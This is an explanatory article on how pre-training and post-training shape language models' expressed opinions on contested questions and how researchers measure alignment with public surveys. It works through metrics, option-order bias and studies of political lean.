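# Should post-trained language models reflect, override or abstain from the opinions in their training text?

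## Base models, post-training and the three choices

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Developers turn such networks into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. They first train the network to predict the text of a very large corpus, most of it web pages, which produces a base model. They then post-train the base model, using a smaller round of training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards, so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of just continuing the text it receives.

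Pre-training and post-training both affect what an assistant answers when people disagree about the right answer. Voters already ask chatbots such questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their vote.

A model's "opinion" means its tendency to give one answer rather than another. The word doesn't imply that the model believes the answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) give the same warning in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* and attribute the opinions in a model's answers to the people who helped make the model. If a model answers "yes" to a question seven times in ten and "no" three times, its opinion distribution on that question is 70% "yes" and 30% "no". The model's default stance is the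 position it takes when the prompt names no perspective.

### How a base model absorbs opinions

During the first phase, the network receives the start of a document and outputs probabilities for the next token. Training then adjusts the network to lower a penalty. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so it is large when that probability was low. Suppose that in a toy corpus the words "The country should admit" are followed by "fewer immigrants" seven times in ten and by "more immigrants" three times. A network that puts 99% on "fewer" gets a penalty near zero in seven cases and a large one in three, for an average of 1.39. An even split averages 0.69. The lowest possible average, 0.61, comes from predicting 70% and 30%, so training pushes the network towards the corpus's own proportions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic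 Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that training on more text from a population should therefore make a model represent that population better.

Real documents give the network far more context than four words. The same sentence ends differently in a trade-union newsletter and in a nationalist pamphlet, and a network that learns the difference predicts both better. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting the next post in a web forum means simulating the people who write there, with their goals and dispositions. A base model therefore has many answers on immigration, each tied to a kind of author, and its default stance depends on which authors the prompt makes likely.

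Ceron and colleagues tried to measure the opinions in the training text. They sampled documents from four collections of pre-training text and had two language models label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents leaned either way. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios from 1.66 to 2.55. The team then compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues with the answers of models trained on them. For the base version of Olmo 3, a model family with openly published training data, the correlation was 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match). For Pythia, an older model, it was 0.66, which with so few issues is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and many of Pythia's answers were invalid. In most of these models, the answers clearly correlate with the text, but this doesn't prove that changing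 the text would change the answers.

### What post-training adds

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages of post-training, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model has seen in training, notes that this stage uses the same next-token penalty as pre-training. The model's opinions therefore shift towards the proportions in the new text, as they did in pre-training. But there is far less of the new text (3 gigabytes of demonstrations for Olmo 3, against about 4 terabytes in its main pre-training corpus), and nearly all of it is in one voice, the assistant's.

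Developers next train the assistant on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, then adjust the assistant so that its replies score highly, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. With either method, if annotators regularly prefer replies favourable to immigration, the assistant will shift towards that view. The effect is weak when the two replies take the same side and differ only in length or tone.

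The last stage is reinforcement learning from rewards that a program can check. The model produces several replies, a rule-based checker scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. A contested policy question has no answer key, so developers use this stage mainly for mathematics and code, but it can still strengthen a model's existing tendencies. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as shifting probability among outputs the model could already give. In one experiment, models were rewarded for producing a film quotation. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. Partial credit for near misses can overcome this limit. If opinions behave like the quotation, a stance that hardly occurs in the corpus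 will be difficult to bring out with an all-or-nothing reward, and developers would need demonstrations first.

### Five sets of opinions

Santurkar and colleagues mention that Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, answered that the death penalty should not exist. We can't tell from the answer alone whether this opinion came from web text, the people who rated Sparrow's replies or rules that DeepMind wrote, or whether the public shares it. People often conflate these when arguing about biased models, so it helps to distinguish five sets of opinions.

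The corpus holds the opinions of people who write a lot, filtered by whoever decided which pages to keep. A survey of a country's adults measures the opinions of its population, giving equal weight to people who never post online and people who post hourly. These opinions can differ widely from those in the corpus, even when every page in it comes from that country.

Annotators are a much smaller group. OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, an early assistant, described its crowdworkers as predominantly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's post-trained models of that period answered most like liberal, educated and well-off Americans, and least like groups such as the old and the widowed. This resemblance suggests that annotators may have influenced the models' opinions, but Santurkar and colleagues caution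 that the crowdworkers and data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public, so outsiders could not trace the shift to particular annotators.

Experts' opinions may match none of these. Economists can say with some authority whether immigration lowers wages in a given trade, but their training gives them no special standing on whether a country should accept lower wages in that trade for the sake of refugees. A developer who defers to experts therefore has to separate questions of fact from questions of value. The developer also has its own views, which enter through its written guidelines, choice of demonstrations and instructions to annotators.

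### Reflect, override, abstain

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Should the country admit fewer immigrants?" Suppose also that in a survey of the country's adults 45% want fewer, 35% want the same number and 20% want more. (The figures are invented.)

A developer who chooses to reflect makes the model's expressed opinions match that spread. In a hundred conversations, the model would favour lower numbers about 45 times. One user might read, "Yes. Housing and schools are stretched already, and I would cut the number." The next might read, "No, I would leave it where it is."

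Overriding means training the model towards a position regardless of how common it is in the corpus or the population. Every user would then get much the same reply, such as "No. Employers cannot fill the jobs they have, and the country should admit more people." The developer could equally choose the opposite position, and may base its choice on expert opinion, the law or its own convictions.

A model that abstains takes no side. It may refuse ("I don't take positions on immigration policy"), avoid the question, or give a balanced answer: "People who want less immigration point to rents and wages, while those who want more point to labour shortages and people fleeing war. Much depends on how you weigh these." Sorensen and colleagues use the term Overton pluralism for answers that include every reasonable position, after the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable.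 Someone has to decide which positions are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range produces false balance.

A developer who chooses abstention still has to decide which questions the model should decline to answer. Santurkar and colleagues hold that any response, even a refusal, encodes an opinion. That seems a little strong for immigration, where a refusal doesn't obviously help either side. But refusing to answer "Should women have the vote?" would treat the question as open, when nearly everyone in a democracy considers it settled.

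An instruction to reflect opinions has to specify whose opinions. Sorensen and colleagues ask of any general-purpose assistant, "who is the target distribution?" It could be the adults of the user's country, the adults of the world or the people who use the product. In a neighbouring country the invented shares might be reversed, and one default distribution cannot match both. An exact match may not be desirable either. Santurkar and colleagues say this about matching American opinion, and a model that reproduces any population's opinions in proportion also reproduces the ugliest ones.

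Reporting what people think is different from expressing a view. "About 45% of adults want fewer immigrants" is a factual statement that readers can check against the survey, and an assistant can make it under any of the three policies. Different models also seem to be better at each task. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares three base models with their post-trained versions on an American survey about economics. The base models were consistently better at emulation, which means answering as individual respondents many times to produce a distribution of answers. The post-trained versions were generally better at estimation, which means stating the percentages directly. The test was small, with only three pairs of models and one survey, but it suggests that an assistant may still describe the variety of public opinion well even if its own answers have lost that variety.

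### Why developers cannot leave the choice unmade

A developer who taught a model good manners without changing its opinions would still be choosing to reflect the opinions of the people who wrote the training text. The experiments so far suggest that teaching manners changes the model's opinions too.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned several base models on two popular datasets: WildChat, which consists of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, and Alpaca, which consists of machine-written instructions and responses. People use both to teach general instruction-following, and neither was meant to instil values. The researchers then asked the models 550 questions on contested topics and had GPT-4o classify the replies as supporting, neutral or opposing. In one small Llama model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral reply on immigration by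 38 percentage points, almost all of it within the first tenth of the training. Alpaca left neutrality about the same and raised support for immigration by 15 points. The same base model thus became cautious or favourable depending on the dataset, which a developer would normally choose for other reasons. Each dataset shifted the model towards the stance most common in its examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

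Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on the issues they tested, so post-training mostly strengthened an existing leaning rather than creating a new one. They also found that political documents were less common in the post-training data than in the pre-training text but far more lopsided, with about 6.3 left-leaning examples for every right-leaning one.

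Training data can shift political answers without containing any politics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 sober, defensible answers to economics questions. The model's answers on criminal justice and the environment then moved left or right, matching the lean of the economics answers. Fine-tuning on 100 chats about music that favoured country songs raised the model's extremity score from 0.09 to 0.65, on a scale that ends at 1, on prompts that probe for hard-right views. The researchers had designed these sets to carry a slant, which ordinary company data may lack, but plausible workplace material, such as advice on personnel policy, also caused shifts. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, offers weaker support. Training a model to name favourite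 sports teams changed its political answers in no consistent direction, and some of the change may be incoherence.

Post-training also narrows answers where no values are at stake. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak". In the open models whose training stages could be compared, supervised fine-tuning moved answers the most towards those that all models share. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for survey questions. The study mixed the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in known proportions and trained three base models on the mixtures in five different ways. On the questions covered in training, all five produced models more one-sided than the mixture, though having the models reason before answering largely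 removed the effect. A developer who wants to keep a 60 to 40 split through post-training will therefore have to take steps to preserve it.

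## How a model's opinions are compared with a survey

To claim that post-training moved a model away from public opinion, researchers have to measure the model and the public on the same scale. The usual method, from Santurkar and colleagues, uses OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys of American adults. The surveys ran between 2017 and 2021 and covered subjects such as guns, privacy and economic inequality. Pew also recorded each respondent's age, party, religion, income and other traits, so researchers can compare a model with the whole country or with one group in it.

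### From a question to two distributions

No survey reaches a perfect cross-section of a country, so Pew gives each respondent a weight, with larger weights for people from groups underrepresented in its sample. The human opinion distribution for a question is the weighted share of respondents who chose each option.

To get the model's distribution, researchers give the model the question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:". They don't put a persona before the question, because they want to measure the model's default distribution. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the researchers look up the probabilities of the option letters.

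Suppose the options run from "a great deal" (A) to "not at all" (D), with E for declining to answer. A base model gives A 24%, B 21%, C 18.75%, D 11.25% and E 5%, and puts the other 20% on tokens that aren't option letters. (All figures in this example are invented.) The researchers leave out that 20% and E, then divide each of the remaining four figures by their total, 75%. This gives an opinion distribution of 32%, 28%, 25% and 15%. They calculate the refusal rate separately as E's share of the probability on all five letters, which is about 6%.

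Santurkar and colleagues checked that the answer letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, which they considered reasonable. A model could pass this check while putting most of its probability on something other than an answer, and the comparison would ignore that part.

### Measuring the distance

Survey options usually have an order, so a good measure should give a model a better score when its answers are closer to people's. If every person answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but many standard measures would rate the two models equally wrong.

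Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability costs the amount moved times the number of steps along the scale. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, when all the probability has to travel from one end to the other. The alignment score for a question is therefore:

alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

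A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither good nor bad", the researchers place it in the middle of the scale.

Suppose the public splits 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 over the four options. The base model splits 0.32, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.15, and its post-trained version 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. For ordered options, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between running totals. The public's running totals are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and the base model's are 0.32, 0.60 and 0.85. The gaps add up to 0.23, and dividing that by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.92. The post-trained model's running totals are 0.97, 0.99 and 1, so its gaps add up to 0.96 and its score is 0.68. The public and both models have the same most common answer, so comparing only top answers would show no difference between them.

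Researchers who compare countries often use a different measure. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, score a model against each country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over questions. To compute this distance for distributions P and Q, one first takes their average, M, and then works out:

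distance = √( ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m) )

Each sum runs over the answer options, and p, q and m are an option's shares in P, Q and M. With base-2 logarithms, the distance lies between 0 and 1. It ignores the order of the options, so it also works for questions whose answers have no natural order, but on an ordered scale it treats neighbouring options as no more alike than distant ones.

The table shows the example under both measures. For comparison, it also includes a model that picks at random and one that has the public's shares in reverse. The last column compares each row with the public's most common answer alone.

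| | A | B | C | D | Alignment with public | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Alignment with top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Base model | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Post-trained model | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Public reversed | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

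### Groups, top answers and refusals

A model's representativeness is its alignment score averaged over all the questions. Group representativeness is the same average, but calculated against the answers of one group, such as Democrats or people over 65, instead of the whole public. No model can score 1 with every group, because the groups disagree. To make the numbers easier to interpret, Santurkar and colleagues also score human groups against each other, for example Democrats against Republicans on climate change.

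The last column of the table shows a version of what Santurkar and colleagues call the modal comparison. They sharpen a group's distribution until nearly all of it is on the group's most common answer, then score the model against the result. In the example, the post-trained model's score rises from 0.68 to 0.99, while the base model's falls from 0.92 to 0.59. A pattern like this indicates default collapse, in which the model gives only the majority's answer. Santurkar and colleagues found this pattern in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, when they compared the model with liberals and moderates.

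"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" leaves refusals out of the score because "refused" doesn't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". The refusal rate can mislead on its own, because a prompt that lists lettered answers and ends in "Answer:" gives a model little opportunity to decline. Text-davinci-003 put about 2% of its probability on refusing, close to the 1.5% of human respondents who refused, although developers encourage such models to avoid taking sides.

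### Option order and wording

The letters that label the answer choices influence the result. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. Every model was substantially biased towards the letter A, and the bias was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. They then reshuffled the answers many times and averaged the results to cancel the bias. After this correction, the base models split their answers almost evenly among the choices, whatever the question. Post-trained models varied more. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was nearer to them than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

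A model that splits its answers evenly will score best with whichever group is most divided, so it can seem to represent that group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in OpinionQA's surveys. Base models had seemed closest to poorer people, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whose answers were the most evenly spread. The models had seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people badly, and those groups had the least even answers. The researchers suggest that the reported shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people after RLHF may also be an artefact of the format.

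The census questions are a harsh test, since a language model has no sex or health insurance and could reasonably split its answers evenly, but the pattern was the same in the opinion surveys. *Emulate or Estimate?* avoided lettered options. Its models answered in free text, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the three base models came closer to the human answers than an even split did in 20 of 21 comparisons. The figure fell to 11 under total variation, which adds up the differences option by option and, unlike Wasserstein distance, ignores the order of the options. The base models therefore usually put their answers in roughly the right part of the scale, even when they got the exact shares wrong. Lettered options seem to hide some of what these models have absorbed about public opinion.

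Santurkar and colleagues had also tested the effect of option order. When they shuffled the options, text-davinci-002's score with US citizens fell from 0.76 to 0.71. That drop is larger than the original gap between the ideological groups it matched best and worst (0.77 for liberals, 0.73 for the very conservative). But the ranking stayed the same, with liberals first and the very conservative last, so the order of the groups is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Shuffling also makes the comparison less fair, because Pew showed its respondents ordinal options in a fixed order, and people are sensitive to order too.

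The bias can also favour options later in the list. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that a small Phi-3 model preferred later options, and that reversing their order moved its average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study reversed the options in half of its samples to balance out this effect.

Survey researchers know that a question's wording affects how people answer. For instance, people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for five such effects, using altered versions of Pew questions. None of the models matched the human pattern on all five, and every model reacted to changes that people ignore, such as typos. Llama 2 models that had gone through RLHF reacted less to leading wording than their base versions did, but their reactions to typos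 and scrambled letters were 81% larger on average. A comparison of base and post-trained models may therefore measure differences in sensitivity to the prompt as well as any difference in opinion. Tjuatja and colleagues also found that models with good alignment scores, meaning that they reproduced human answer shares well, did not necessarily react to question changes as people do.

### Forced choice and free text

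People rarely ask a chatbot to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared post-trained models' first-token probabilities with their written answers and found that the two were badly mismatched, especially on sensitive topics where a model is likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers also change less when researchers alter the prompt. Both papers recommend evaluating models by their written answers.

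Even written answers depend on how much freedom the prompt allows. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire with 62 propositions, four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that had given it to language models used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues left out the forcing instruction, four of their ten models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. Of 100 non-answers they read, 95% stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. A forced choice therefore records a stance where the model would otherwise have abstained.

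The results also depended on how the prompt forced a choice. GPT-4 almost never complied, even when the prompt added "or I will lose my job". Tjuatja and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 out of their study for a similar reason. Among models that did comply, small changes in phrasing had large effects. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, shifted its position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. It stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout, so its general direction was more stable than its exact position.

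Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write short pieces, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On about a third of the propositions (19 of 62 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model mostly agreed when choosing from set options but mostly disagreed in free text. The reverse never happened, which suggests that part of the "opinion" in the multiple-choice version was a tendency to agree.

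*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent and manageable way to compare many models, and cites evidence that their political lean is in the same direction across different questionnaires. This is a fair defence of broad comparisons, but it doesn't justify claims about what a model will tell a user. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a particular setting, such as how a model writes opinion pieces, and testing whether rewording changes the result.

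Free text also has a drawback, because someone has to sort the replies. The classifier that Röttger and colleagues used agreed with human labels at least 99% of the time, but it only had to sort replies into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". The judge in *Emulate or Estimate?* had to choose among four graded options, and its agreement with an expert was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

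### How much of the measurement is noise

Some researchers place models on the Inglehart-Welzel map of the world's cultures, which uses ten survey questions to arrange countries along two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how stable a model's position on the map is. They asked 12 models the ten questions using 30 versions of the opening instructions, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds.

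For each model and question, they added the spread across versions to the spread across seeds, then divided the sum by the spread between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that noise outweighs the differences between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone alone moved one model 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between actual countries. Newer and larger models were not reliably steadier. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, but many of the changes must have been small, since the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

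Two models had no position because they refused to answer some questions. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 versions. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the questions that best separate cultures are also the ones that safety training makes models most likely to refuse. Rewording a question to get around a refusal can add noise. When the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, that question became the noisiest of the ten.

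Their ratio measures whether researchers can tell one model from another, so it can be high simply because the models agree. A tilt that all the models share can still show through the noise, and all ten models with a position did land in the self-expression half of the map. The study therefore casts more doubt on precise coordinates than on the broad finding of a Western lean. Even a perfectly steady answer might not measure culture in the sense the survey's designers intended. Durmus and colleagues give a similar warning about their own work, since these surveys were written for people.

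### Old surveys

Survey answers go out of date. The Pew answers in *Emulate or Estimate?* date from 2019, while the training text of its models runs to 2024 or 2025. Nobody knows whether such a model reproduces the opinions of one period or a blend of several. OpinionQA includes a question about whether abortion will be legal in 2050, which Pew asked before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. A model trained on later text could match today's public and still score badly against those answers. This matters less when researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version, because both are scored against the same answers. Even then, if post-training adds newer text, it could move the model towards current opinion and lower its score.

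### Reading a low score

In the table, the post-trained model and the reversed distribution get similar scores, 0.68 and 0.67, although the model gives the public's most popular answer nearly every time and the reversed distribution leans the opposite way from the public. A low score can mean that a model's answers are too narrow or that they favour different options from the public's, and the two problems need different remedies. Comparing each distribution with the top answer separates them, giving 0.99 for the post-trained model and 0.33 for the reversed distribution. Averages over hundreds of questions can hide the difference, so researchers also need to look at the distributions.

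A low score also doesn't establish what a model will tell users. Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether alignment on multiple-choice questions carries over to conversation, and the reversed answers that Röttger and colleagues found show that it sometimes doesn't.

A low score isn't necessarily a fault either. A developer who overrides public opinion on purpose should expect one, and a model that abstains in conversation may get one from answer letters it would never have chosen unprompted. Santurkar and colleagues offer their measures as probes for finding groups that a model misrepresents, and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". Their reason is that a perfect match would also copy the public's prejudices. The table suggests another reason, which is that a developer could raise the post-trained model's score from 0.68 to 0.83 by making it answer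 at random, though its answers would carry no information about what the public thinks.

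## Base and post-trained models against American public opinion

Santurkar and colleagues made the first large comparison in 2023. They gave their 1,498 Pew questions to nine models, three from AI21 Labs and six from OpenAI, and scored how closely each model's answers matched those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Republicans, Catholics and college graduates. Newer systems have replaced all nine, so the scores don't describe any assistant in use today. Much of the later research builds on or disputes the pattern in those scores.

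### Scores before and after human feedback

OpenAI's davinci, a base model from the GPT-3 family, scored 0.791 against the general public. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, scored 0.70. *The Politics of Language Models*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, gives human scores for comparison. Across 60 groups of Americans, the average score against the whole public was 0.949 and the lowest was 0.865, so both models were further from the public than any of the groups. Santurkar and colleagues liken most of the models' scores to the agreement between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

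About 70% of text-davinci-003's distance from the public was therefore already present in davinci. However, OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model, so some of the difference between the two models may come from pre-training rather than post-training.

Davinci was about equally close to "very conservative" respondents (0.772) and to liberals (0.774). Text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 with the very conservative and 0.721 with liberals. It therefore resembled liberals less than davinci did, although researchers often describe the change as a shift towards them. Its resemblance to the very conservative fell about twice as much. Among income and education groups, lower-income people were closest to the base models, and educated, wealthy people were closest to the RLHF models.

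All nine models represented some groups badly, including people over 65, widowed people and those who regularly attend religious services. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute much of this to how evenly each group's answers are split. Three large post-trained Llama models at first seemed to break this pattern, but one of them, Llama 2 70B Chat, fit it once the researchers averaged over different option orders. The ideological ranking persisted when the options were shuffled, so the liberal shift isn't purely an effect of option order, though its size remains uncertain.

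Asking a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers slightly closer to that group's. Text-davinci-003's score rose from 0.718 to 0.767 with Democrats and from 0.679 to 0.748 with Republicans when the prompt told it to answer as a member of that party. Most gains were around 0.05. Santurkar and colleagues found that this prompting generally did not change which groups a model represented better than others.

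### A move and a narrowing

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option. Americans rarely agree that much, even on questions that aren't very contentious, so a model like this will score badly against almost any group, whatever the group's politics. The score doesn't separate this loss of spread from any shift in the model's average position.

For example, suppose the public splits evenly across four ordered options, numbered 1 to 4. One model never picks options 1 or 4, while another picks all four options but favours option 1.

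| | A | B | C | D | Average position | Standard deviation | Alignment with public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Narrowed model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Moved model | 0.475 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 1.12 | 0.83 |

Both models score 0.83. The narrowed model matches the public's average position but has less than half its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The moved model has exactly the public's spread, but its average is half a step lower.

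The Wasserstein distance adds up the sizes of the gaps between running totals and ignores their signs. Adding the gaps with their signs gives the difference between the two averages. For the moved model, every gap has the same sign, so the difference in averages (0.5) accounts for the whole distance. For the narrowed model, the gaps are −0.25, 0 and 0.25, which cancel out. Researchers can therefore report the difference in averages alongside the total distance, and treat the rest as a change in shape.

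A difference in averages doesn't prove that a model's politics have changed. If 60% of people say "yes" and a model says "yes" every time, its average has moved a long way, but only because it dropped the minority's answer. Over many questions, a model that always gives the majority answer will move left on some and right on others, so a consistent direction is better evidence of a political shift. In OpinionQA, scores fell with both liberals and the very conservative, as they would if the model were dropping minority answers. But they fell by different amounts, which suggests that the average position moved too.

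The two changes can also occur separately. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites Bisbee and colleagues, who found that synthetic survey answers could match the population's averages while varying much less than real ones. Nearly half of the statistical relationships, such as between a trait and an attitude, that they estimated from the synthetic answers differed significantly from those in the human data.

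### Votes for Biden and Trump

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, tested whether post-trained models lean consistently in one political direction. They had 18 models choose between Joe Biden, then the presumptive Democratic nominee, and Donald Trump in the 2024 American presidential race. Each model chose 100 times, with the order of the names swapped in half of the runs and a prompt designed to get around refusals. Sixteen models chose Biden every time, while Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times and Alpaca 84 times.

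They repeated the vote with the base versions of three of these models:

| Model family | Base model's votes for Biden | Post-trained model's votes for Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 85 | 100 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 47 | 100 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 100 | 100 |

Narrowing alone could explain Llama's change. Its base model favoured Biden by odds of 5.7 to 1, and cubing those odds, which favours neither candidate, would give Biden more than 99% of the votes. Cubing Mixtral's odds would have lowered Biden's share from 47% to 41%, so a move towards Biden is a more likely explanation for Mixtral's change. Qwen's result can't show narrowing or a move towards Biden, because its base model had already reached the maximum.

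These counts are weaker evidence of political preference than they appear. All 15 of base Llama's votes for Trump came when the prompt listed Trump first, so they may reflect the order of the names more than any preference. Mixtral's 47 out of 100 votes is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, which a model that ignored the question would also produce.

Potter and colleagues therefore also asked the models open questions about the candidates' policies on 45 topics, such as what positive effects a policy has. They replaced the candidates' names in the replies with "A" and "B", then used a word list to score how positive each reply was. On neutral questions, the base models' replies about Biden's policies scored 0.127 higher on average than those about Trump's, and the gap for the post-trained versions was 0.184. The gap was also larger after post-training on questions about positive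 effects (0.159, up from 0.070) and negative effects (0.117, up from 0.012). All three increases were statistically significant.

A word list is a crude measure because it can score a factual reply about deportation as more negative than a factual reply about childcare. Both versions of a model answered the same questions, though, so subject matter alone can't explain the increase. A base model that drifts off topic could still produce a smaller gap without being any less partisan. The results suggest that the base models already had a lean and that it became more visible after post-training, but they don't show how much of the increase is a change of position.

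### What a score near the centre means

Political orientation tests, by contrast, seem at first to show that base models have no lean. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 such tests to 24 conversational models, repeating each test ten times per model. On the Political Compass Test, where each axis runs from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions, in the left-libertarian quadrant. Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre, although the Nolan Test classed most of them as centrist.

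Rozado then tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Their scores were very close to the centre and mostly indistinguishable from the scores produced by picking answers at random.

A test-taker can score in the centre by holding moderate views on everything, or by holding strong views that cancel out. Someone who wants to nationalise the banks and abolish income tax may get the same economic score as someone who is content with both as they are. Answering at random also gives a central score, since the left-wing and right-wing answers balance out over a long test. Rozado thinks the base models scored in the centre because their answers cancelled out. A model he had fine-tuned to be moderate also scored in the centre, but its answers were consistently moderate.

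There is good evidence that the base models were often incoherent. Even with prompts ending in phrases such as "I select the answer:", 42% of their responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the conversational models. When Rozado removed those endings and changed some other settings, the base models' invalid responses rose to 60%. He used GPT-3.5 to match each response to one of the test's options, and checked a sample himself. In that sample, he agreed with GPT-3.5 on 93% of the conversational models' responses but only 56% of the base models'. He calls the base model results inconclusive, and says pre-training might give models a left-leaning tendency that appears only once fine-tuning, even if politically neutral, teaches them to answer coherently.

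Later results make that possibility more plausible. In Rozado's follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), base models again scored near the centre on orientation tests, but three other methods showed a very mild left lean. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers to the tests may have hidden this lean. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base version already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, but that the signal in base models was weak. Olmo 3's base version had no statistically significant stance on two of eight policy issues, and a model trained on the Pile, an older corpus, had none on four.

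A score near the centre is therefore weak evidence that a base model is neutral, and it may exaggerate the effect of post-training. If a base model leans slightly left but answers half the questions at random, its score will be near the centre. Training it to stop answering at random will move its score left, even if its underlying tendency stays the same.

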